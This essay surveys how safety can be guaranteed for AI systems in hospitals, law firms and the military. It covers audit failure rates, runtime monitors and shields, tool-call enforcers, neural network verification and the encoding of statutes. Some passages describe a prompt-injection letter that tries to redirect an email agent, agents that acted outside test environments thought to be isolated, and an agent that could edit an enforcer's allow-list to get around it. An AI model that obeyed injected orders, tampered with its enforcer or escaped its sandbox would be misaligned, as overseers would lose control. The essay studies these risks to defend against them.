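Amer and colleagues argue that regulators should count this harm too, because a refusal can withhold a warning or a remedy. A system that must never be wrong also has to refuse some questions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that under strict definitions, a system that people trust never to make a false claim must fail to solve some problems that people can solve. Their examples are specially constructed programs and puzzles, so a hospital could not use the theorem to estimate how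 many ordinary questions would go unanswered.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Amer and colleagues recommend that any rule defined by meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use and the adversary to which that rate applies, and who reviews mistakes. A hospital might accept one dangerous answer in a million questions from staff on adult wards, and also require that a team of outside experts fail to break the system in 200 hours. These limits need separate tests, because a random sample of staff questions reveals little about whether experts could make the system fail.

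Clinicians could check the limit for staff by grading a random sample of real answers, including refusals, and repeating this whenever the model or its use changed. An independent team could check the limit for attackers by spending the same amount of time and money on each new release and publishing how long its first successful attack took. Buyers would also need to know that they received the filter that the testers examined. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) offers a way to prove that a particular filter ran, though not that its decisions were correct.

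If attacks took longer with each release and the failure rates found in audits stayed within the limit, hospitals and law firms would have less reason to pay for proofs where a filter already worked well. If outside teams kept breaking new releases within days, developers could not honestly claim an upper bound on failures under attack, and armed forces would need some other protection against strikes that nobody can undo. Audits could not confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion, because a hospital with 10,000 questions a day would need more than 800 years to collect the required three billion answers.

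## What a runtime enforcer can and cannot guarantee

A runtime enforcer blocks a forbidden dose however often the model proposes one, so it matters less that audits cannot confirm that the model's failure rate is very low. But some duties require an action, and an enforcer that can only block actions cannot ensure that the model takes it.

### Duties to refrain and duties to act

A safety property is a rule that nothing forbidden ever happens, such as "Never send a client's file outside the firm." "Eventually obtain the patient's consent" is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. No finite log can prove that an agent violated the consent rule, because an agent that has worked for a month without asking could still ask tomorrow.

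*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines safety and liveness properties in terms of runs. A run is the full sequence of a system's actions, which may be infinite. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Many duties, such as "ask for consent, and never operate without it", combine the two.

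Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a violation. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. Each run must keep or break the rule on its own, because the monitor observes only one run. If the start of a run breaks the rule, the whole run must count as a violation, even if a later step might have put things right, because the monitor has no information about later steps. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor would never halt the run.

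One of Schneider's examples is a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. A law firm could use the same kind of monitor to stop an agent from sending anything outside the firm once it has opened a privileged file.

He contrasts this with a seller who has taken payment for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor can halt a hospital's scheduling agent but cannot make it ask for the patient's consent.

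Hospitals can solve part of this problem by restating the duty as a ban. "Never operate before the record shows consent" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by not opening the booking until then. The ban protects patients from operations they did not agree to, but they could still wait indefinitely if nobody asks for their consent.

A deadline also turns a duty to act into a safety property, because "alert a nurse within five minutes" is violated at a definite moment. Schneider shows that halting the program still cannot enforce this rule, since time keeps passing after the program stops. Halting does work if the limit is set in steps instead of minutes. For example, a monitor can halt an agent that has taken twenty actions without reporting to a supervisor, before it takes a twenty-first.

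Some secrecy rules are not even properties of a single run. Suppose a hospital assistant answers "none recorded" when someone asks about most patients' psychiatric history, but declines to answer for the few patients who have one. Each refusal seems discreet on its own, but anyone who compares it with the other answers can tell that the patient has a psychiatric history. Whether a reply leaks information depends on how the assistant would have replied in other cases, and a monitor has no record of those. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. Here, that rule might be that the assistant never answers this question about anyone.

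### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors with more options, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. It can therefore hold back a series of actions and release them all once the series obeys the rule. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

Suppose a rule says that if an agent does anything, it must eventually write an audit entry. This is a liveness property, because a missing entry can always come later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back all the agent's actions until the entry arrives. If it never does, none of them takes effect. Similarly, a law firm could hold back an agent's changes to a case file until a lawyer approves them.

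Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for every renewal property, as long as doing nothing obeys the rule and a program can decide whether any finite record obeys it. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when the run keeps reaching points where the record so far obeys it. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

The class leaves out other useful rules, such as one requiring a monitoring agent to eventually close every patient alert it opens. Suppose the agent always opens a new alert before closing the last one. It eventually closes every alert, but once it has opened the first, at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the agent's work until all alerts were closed would never release it.

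A monitor can hold back an action only if it can postpone the action's effects. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Releasing a weapon is similar, because it cannot be done provisionally. A monitor also cannot insert an action that it lacks the means to perform, such as one that needs a secret key. It can insert a request for a patient's consent, but only the patient can give that consent.

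| Duty | Monitor that can only halt | Monitor that can also hold back and insert |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a client's file outside the firm | Enforces it | Enforces it |
| Never operate before the record shows consent | Enforces it | Enforces it |
| Eventually write an audit entry | Cannot enforce it | Enforces it by holding back the agent's work |
| Alert a nurse within five minutes | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it if it can send the alert itself |
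| Eventually obtain consent | Cannot enforce it | Can ask, but cannot supply the answer |
| Reveal nothing about a diagnosis | Can enforce only a stricter rule | Can enforce only a stricter rule |

### Planning ahead with a shield

A monitor that waits until the last step before a violation may act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Their shields are designed to intervene while the violation can still be avoided.

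For example, suppose a vehicle must stay out of a closed zone, such as the grounds of a hospital. It is *d* squares away from the zone and moves at *v* squares per step. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then it moves at the new speed. The rule is that *d* must stay above 0.

If the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it travels *v* − 1 squares in the next step, *v* − 2 in the one after, and so on until it stops. These add up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2 squares. At least one square must be left over, so the vehicle can still avoid the zone exactly when:

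*d* ≥ 1 + *v*(*v* − 1)/2

Suppose the vehicle is 5 squares from the zone and moving at speed 3. The formula requires 4 squares at that speed, so the vehicle can still stop in time. A filter that looks one step ahead checks only whether the next move would enter the zone. Holding speed 3 leaves 2 squares, so the filter allows it. But the vehicle still needs 4 squares, and even full braking now takes it into the zone. The shield applies the formula to the position after each possible move, so it allows only braking.

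| | With the one-step filter | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Distance 5, speed 3 | Distance 5, speed 3 |
| After step 1 | Holds speed: distance 2, speed 3 | Brakes: distance 3, speed 2 |
| After step 2 | Brakes: distance 0, speed 2, inside the zone | Brakes: distance 2, speed 1 |
| After step 3 | – | Stops: distance 2, speed 0 |

The shield does not force the final stop. With 2 squares left at speed 1, the vehicle could also have moved one square closer and stopped there.

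Most systems have no simple formula for the safe states, so software finds them by elimination. In this example, it would start with every state in which *d* is above 0 and remove those in which every available action leads into the zone, such as distance 2 at speed 3. It would then remove those in which every action leads into the zone or to a removed state, such as distance 3 at speed 3, and repeat this step until no more states can be removed. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the calculation as a game against an environment that makes the worst moves the world model allows. The finished shield blocks any action that could lead out of the remaining states.

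Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. To limit wear, the inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. The shield needs no information about how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the learning agent must learn. Even so, the game for this simple tank has 602 states.

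Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the world model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so any behaviour the model rules out counts as a win for the shield in the game. If the model ruled out an inflow of 5 litres a second but a faulty valve let that much into the tank, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof.

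A wrong sensor reading can be just as harmful. Suppose the vehicle's sensor shows 5 squares when the true distance is 3, and the speed is again 3. The shield orders full braking, but the vehicle enters the zone two steps later. If engineers know that the sensor never overstates the distance by more than 2 squares, they can add 2 to the required distance. The guarantee then holds because the vehicle brakes earlier, but the vehicle can no longer use some routes close to the zone.

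Engineers also have to keep a corrective shield running after training. Because the shield replaces every unsafe choice with a safe one, the agent does not have to learn to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent may still make some unsafe choices after training even if it was penalised for each one.

Real brakes sometimes fail, so no distance is safe in every case. Suppose each attempt to brake has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, and a failure leaves the speed unchanged. From distance 5 at speed 3, a single failure at speed 3 or 2 puts the vehicle in the zone, so the risk is about 0.2% even if it tries to brake at every step. From distance 7, no single failure puts it in the zone, and the risk falls to about four in a million.

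A probabilistic shield can use calculations like these to block actions that would raise the risk above a set limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns the probabilistic model, which is useful when nobody knows how often the brakes fail. But a team that relies on a learned failure rate has to show that the data support it, which brings back some of the difficulties of testing.

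### A simple controller in reserve

Ammann's design, in which a cautious controller stands by while an advanced AI runs the machine, resembles an older one called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) traces Simplex to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. She describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with list sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and they set a time limit. When the fast program finishes, a verified checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.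 The final output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

Citation checks in legal drafting have a similar structure. The drafting tool can find cases by any method, as long as a simple program looks up each one before filing. If a citation fails the check, the program can return the draft to a lawyer, but it has no slower, reliable method of writing the brief to fall back on.

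An aircraft poses a harder problem, because software often cannot tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to carry out a command only if the aircraft would remain within the limits of stable flight. His real example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on control laws that engineers developed for the older 747 and had relied on for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. Fighter aircraft use a related design to avoid collisions, and Sha applies the same reasoning to infusion pumps that patients operate themselves.

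Simplex usually restricts the machine more than a shield does. A shield permits any action after which some sequence of moves would keep the machine safe, while Simplex permits an action only if its simple backup controller could keep the machine safe afterward, even when a more capable controller could do so. But with Simplex, engineers need to understand only the backup controller and the machine, and don't have to work out the best response in every state.

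The original design deals mainly with software faults. Ice on the wings can change how the aircraft responds to both controllers, and the simple one may then fail to recover from positions engineers had calculated to be safe.

### Enforcers for learned policies and AI agents

A dose limit is a single rule, whereas soldiers, lawyers and doctors follow many rules with exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues (2021, 2022) developed supervisors that apply explicit norms to the behaviour of learned policies. Jahn and colleagues accept that people can understand and verify such rules, but object that someone has to supply a fixed set in advance that captures everything morally relevant, which is hard to do for general-purpose systems.

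A fixed set of rules can still include exceptions. For example, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses nine rules with "unless" clauses for a care robot and reports negligible delay. Jahn and colleagues' objection is stronger for situations that nobody listed. A supervisor also needs a procedure, such as the fixed priorities that Drechsler and Plump propose, for cases in which every available action breaks some norm.

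Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software to, for example, send an email or change a record. An enforcer can check each request before the other software carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing the enforcer's rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, if the agent tries to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the enforcer asks the user for confirmation.

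Users can write different rules for different settings. Wang and colleagues note that a hospital may forbid an agent from adjusting drug doses without human oversight, while a research laboratory allows it. A rule can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or make a language model re-examine the plan. Re-examination gives much weaker protection than the other two, because nothing guarantees that the model will notice the problem.

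Wang and colleagues tested their own rules and also had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write some.

| Test | Rules from Wang and colleagues | Rules from o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky computer code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Hazardous robot actions | Prevented all of them | Found 70.96%; 95.56% of warnings were correct |
| Traffic-law scenarios | Prevented all violations | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 |

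The checks took only milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to stop anyone from using them. Coverage is a bigger problem, because an enforcer lets through whatever its rules do not describe. The rules o1 generated missed about 29 of every 100 hazardous robot actions. Even the perfect scores apply only to the hazards in the tests, which for robots fell into ten categories. A hospital would have to check whether its rules cover what can go wrong on its wards, for example by threat modelling.

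CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects agents against prompt injection. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to email a client a summary of a letter from the opposing side. One language model, which never reads the letter, turns the request into a short program. Another reads the letter and writes the summary but cannot call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules.

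A hidden order in the letter to send the file to a stranger cannot change the program. At worst, it can make the model that reads the letter return a false value, such as the stranger's address. The interpreter blocks the email if the firm's rules accept only addresses from the firm's own records. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, while keeping task performance comparable. But labels do not show whether a value is true. If the letter gives a false deadline, the summary may repeat it, and the label will show only that the deadline came from the letter.

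CaMeL's plan exists as a program before the agent acts, so other software can analyse it in advance. Schneider's result does not cover such analysis, because the analysis can consider every path through the program, while a monitor has only the steps taken so far. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about what must always or eventually happen, and aims to verify plans before they run, including for liveness. For example, a checker might confirm that every path through a plan includes a message to the client. The proof would still assume that each step finishes and that the mail server works.

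### Four assumptions

All these enforcers work only if every relevant action passes through them, the information they use is correct, a safe fallback exists, and nothing alters them.

Engineers can easily overlook a route around the enforcer. Schneider warns that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one, some of which may be hidden deep in the system. In 2026, agents from more than one leading AI laboratory acted outside test environments that their developers had thought were isolated.

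The set of routes can also change after engineers have checked it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that agents may select new tools while running, and that armed forces may add further agents after certification. If an army approves an enforcer for ten tools, the approval gives no assurance about an eleventh. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems will behave. They think it could support narrower claims, including claims about constraints enforced at runtime, if the methods mature.

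A tool-call enforcer, like a vehicle's shield, can make the wrong decision if its information is incorrect. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning their son. If the contact list wrongly marks a colleague named Bob as family, the enforcer will allow a transfer to him without the user's confirmation, even though the rule and the enforcer are both working as intended.

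A shield needs at least one safe action in every state it can reach. Two shields that each meet this requirement may not meet it together. Suppose the vehicle is 5 squares from the closed zone at speed 3, with a truck close behind. The shield for the zone allows only braking, while a separate shield against collisions from behind forbids braking, so no action remains. Where the world model makes it possible, engineers can avoid this by computing one shield for both rules, which would keep the vehicle out of that position. Monitors that halt a program are easier to combine. Schneider shows that a program under several of them satisfies all their rules, but this helps only when stopping is safe.

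To keep the enforcer intact, Schneider requires that the monitored program cannot write to the enforcer's memory. Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. He and his colleagues also planned to put this controller in dedicated hardware, where operating system faults could not affect it.

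Language-model agents need to be similarly separated from the data their enforcers use. An agent may have permission to edit files on the computer that stores the list of approved email recipients. If it can add a name to that list, it can send a forbidden email without changing the enforcer.

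## What can be proved about a neural network itself

An enforcer that nobody can tamper with may still depend on a neural network for facts, such as which buildings are hospitals. In other cases, the rule applies to the network's own output, such as a paragraph of legal argument, which no simpler program can judge. Some researchers therefore want proofs about the network as well as the software around it.

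They usually try to prove that for every input in a stated region, the output stays in a stated set. If *f* is the network, *X* the region and *Y* the set:

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

For a vision network, *X* might contain every image that differs from a given photograph of a hospital by at most one brightness level per pixel. *Y* would contain the outputs in which "hospital" gets the highest score. This property is called local robustness. Other properties restrict the direction in which an output can change. For example, a hospital might want proof that a dosing network never recommends more of a drug when a patient's kidney function falls and nothing else changes.

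### Bounding a small network by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant. In many networks, it then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces a negative total with 0 and leaves other totals alone. Suppose a toy network recommends a dose in milligrams from two patient measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has three neurons:

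*a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*b* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)

dose = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

The rule is that the dose must never exceed 3.5 milligrams. Interval propagation works through the network one layer at a time and calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could have. Here *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 2, so the dose lies between 0 and 4. Because this range extends above 3.5, it does not prove the rule.

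Yet the network does obey the rule. None of the totals is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and *a* + *b* equals 2*x*₁ + 1, which lies between 1 and 3. The method got 4 because it records the range of each neuron but not how their values are related, so it added the highest *a*, which requires *x*₂ to be 1, to the highest *b*, which requires *x*₂ to be 0.

The bounds loosen with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. In this example, the calculated range is twice as wide as the real one after two layers. If a network repeated the same pattern of sums and differences for twenty layers, with constants that kept every total positive, the calculated range would be 1,024 times as wide as the real one.

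One remedy is to split the region and check each part separately:

| Range of *x*₂ | *a* | *b* | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

Both halves satisfy the rule, so the proof is complete. But halving every input of a network with 30 inputs would produce more than a billion parts. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges, so that *x*₂ cancels out. The best current tools combine splitting with formulas.

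### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Verifiers can also split the problem into cases by neuron, because each ReLU either passes its total on or outputs 0. The maximum number of combinations doubles with each neuron, reaching 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 neurons. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this growth limited what early solvers could handle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that delays each split until it is necessary and could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

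Researchers used a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, to test a method of proving properties of neural networks. The prototype has 45 networks of 300 neurons, each of which takes five numbers describing the situation and scores five possible advisories. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with about two minutes for each check. The tools proved 139 properties and disproved the other 47 by finding counterexamples.

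No known method verifies every ReLU network quickly, because the problem is NP-complete. One set of competition problems illustrates this by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron computing ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Proving that every choice makes at least one such neuron output 1 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method does. Four tools still solved all 100 puzzles in the competition.

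The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
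| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, some of which involved changing a single pixel, but settled under two thirds of those for transformers about 1,800 times smaller. The drone proofs cover a controller combined with a world model, a second small network that engineers trained to imitate the drone's physics, so they apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

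Proofs are harder to obtain for wider regions of inputs. Another set of problems used image classifiers trained to make verification easier. One of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep the correct label if every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove that 35.5% would keep the correct label under changes of that size. An army would have to decide whether to accept a target classifier that was wrong so often, even with a proof covering some of its correct answers.

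Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but it incurred ten penalties on other networks. Rounding is also a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

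### How far this is from a language model

Even Maini and colleagues' small language model has 12 times as many weights as VGG-16 and more than 22,000 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table. The designers of those transformers had also reduced the number of layers and simplified the architecture to make them easier to verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the largest network in the competition was no bigger than the year before.

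The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to a legal or medical assistant. One is meant to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other to recognise medical queries, where a chatbot might give harmful advice. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted every version into numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gave every point in the box the same correct label.

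It found a counterexample in 61% of the boxes. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces, so it may not correspond to a mistake a patient could encounter. A proof may also fail to cover some real sentences, because an unusual rewording may produce numbers outside the box, and it does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A hospital could still use such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger model, and the guarantee would cover the filter's behaviour inside the boxes where a proof was found.

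### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Researchers have several ways to get a guarantee without tracing every possible value through a large network. Each gives up something different.

Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, where *p* is above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the result:

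*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Suppose the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "hospital". By the 3/*n* rule, *p* is then at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. If σ is 0.2, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, *R* is 0.55.

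That would cover a large change to a single value, but only about a third of a brightness level per value if an attacker changed all 150,528 values in a VGG-16 image equally. The guarantee assumes that the system in use takes the same vote and that any change to the image is small by this measure, which a tarpaulin over a red cross on the roof would not be.

Conformal methods use past cases to bound an error rate. Suppose a network predicts the dose each patient needs, and a pharmacist compares its predictions for 99 earlier patients with the doses they turned out to need. The pharmacist ranks the errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 2 milligrams. If the next patient is drawn from the same population, the prediction error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The right dose therefore has at least a 95% chance of being within 2 milligrams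 of the prediction.

Conformal methods work on networks of any size. Ladner and colleagues describe two competition tools that use them, and the developers of one note that these methods handle larger networks but give only probabilistic guarantees. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones, as does a failure rate measured in tests. It is also an average, so a 95% guarantee could hold even if 5% of patients were children and the prediction was wrong for every one of them.

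Compact proofs, by contrast, use an understanding of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a stated set of inputs. The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long calculation rather than a false guarantee.

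In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well one-layer transformers pick the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, checking every possible list means running the network about 16.8 million times. Knowing how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and copies it, makes it possible to replace much of that work with checks on the weights. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs.

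The main obstacle was that the explanations left small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for all of these errors, and they add up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating their typical effect instead, but the resulting bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold in the worst case. The bound also assumes that the stated inputs match those in use. This is easy to ensure for lists of numbers, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that lawyers will ask.

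### "Does not deceive" and "respects proportionality"

All these methods need an exact statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and nobody has one for deception. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether a drug is in stock, and it answers "no" when the drug is on the shelf. The answer is a mistake if the assistant had no record of the drug, but it may be a lie if the assistant had the record and concealed it. Both cases have the same question and answer, so no rule about inputs and outputs alone can separate them. A rule about the network's internal numbers would need an exact account of which numbers mean the assistant knows the drug is there.

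Panigrahy and Sharan precisely define a property that resembles honesty, in which a system must answer correctly or abstain. The definition requires questions with definite answers, such as whether a program always stops, and even then a system that meets it cannot give some correct answers. In a simplified version of their argument, a program runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program always stops, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A system that never makes a false claim cannot answer that the program always stops, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this, but the system cannot give that answer. The definition also allows true but misleading statements.

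Proportionality has a similar problem. To prove that a network never approves a disproportionate strike, engineers would need to specify exactly which strikes have excessive expected harm to civilians. An army could instead set a limit, such as five estimated civilian deaths, and prove that the network rejects every strike above it. But a strike expected to kill two civilians can be unlawful if it gains almost nothing, and the proof would not rule out the network approving it.

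### AI that writes proofs

Supporters of proof reply that AI is making formal verification much easier. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that AI succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three programming languages used to write machine-checked code. He expects these rates to rise quickly, and his collaborators are verifying the messaging app Signal. As in his earlier plan with Omohundro, the proofs would be about ordinary code that AI helps to write, not about neural networks.

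Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and received no penalties for wrong answers. Researchers using AI can therefore already build verifiers nearly as good as the best ones that specialists have developed over many years.

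Faster proof would help most where people already have an exact rule, such as a dose formula, and can write a program that follows it. Tegmark's plan is harder to apply to a legal brief, because nobody knows how to replace the network that writes it with ordinary code. A better prover also can't make a false claim true. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each refuted 662 of 1,080 sentence-classifier properties, and fixing those would require a better classifier or a narrower claim.

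## Legal AI and whether a rule can be written down exactly

However fast AI becomes at writing proofs, someone still has to state the rule exactly. Law is a good test of whether people can do this, because legislators try to write precise rules, programmers have been turning statutes into code for more than forty years, and courts decide which reading of a disputed rule is correct.

### Open texture and exceptions

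The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers a family car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of language. A general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe where its meaning does not settle whether it applies. A more exact definition gives clear answers but often wrong ones. If the council defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, it bans electric wheelchairs and admits hovercraft, probably without intending either.

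A program can apply a ban on vehicles perfectly once someone has decided what counts as a vehicle, but borderline cases make that hard to decide. The same problem arises with "misleading" a court and "excessive" harm to civilians in war.

Legal rules also have exceptions. The park's ban, for example, might not apply to an ambulance on an emergency call. A rule that holds unless an exception applies is called defeasible. In ordinary logic, adding facts never overturns a conclusion that already follows, but in defeasible logic it can. A program using defeasible logic looks for a rule that supports the conclusion, then for every rule that supports the opposite. It accepts the conclusion only if each opposing rule either does not apply or ranks lower. The ranking resembles the priorities that Drechsler and Plump give to ethical properties.

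*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) gives an example from Australian copyright law. One rule forbids anyone except the copyright owner to reproduce a literary work, while another permits fair dealing with the work for research. If both apply and neither ranks higher, a program that encodes them reaches no conclusion. Once the coder ranks the second rule above the first, the program concludes that the researcher may copy the work. The logic handles the exception exactly, but someone still has to tell the program that the copying was fair. The Copyright Act lists five matters to consider when deciding that, but people have to weigh them.

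### What encoding has achieved

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. In simplified form, the first clause became:

*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act took effect, and a parent of *x* was then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom

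The program asked its user for facts such as dates and places of birth, and it could show which rules had led to its answer. A version with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would need about 500. They found less ambiguity than they had expected, and could usually work out which reading Parliament had intended. However, they had chosen a favourable case, because the Act was largely self-contained and no court had yet interpreted it.

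The program left vague terms such as "good character" undefined. It assumed that these conditions held and included them in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." Where a minister could relax a requirement, the program included a condition that the minister had decided to do so. People still had to make these judgements, but the code expressed everything else exactly.

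Exceptions caused more trouble. The program treated a statement as false if it could not prove it. This works for most exceptions, because someone who cannot be shown to fall under an exception usually doesn't. But under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is presumed to be the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If both parents were unknown, a program that used the same method throughout could not prove that either qualified, so it would conclude that neither did and deny the child citizenship, contrary to the Act's intent. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program set this presumption aside only when it knew who both parents were and the user confirmed that neither qualified.

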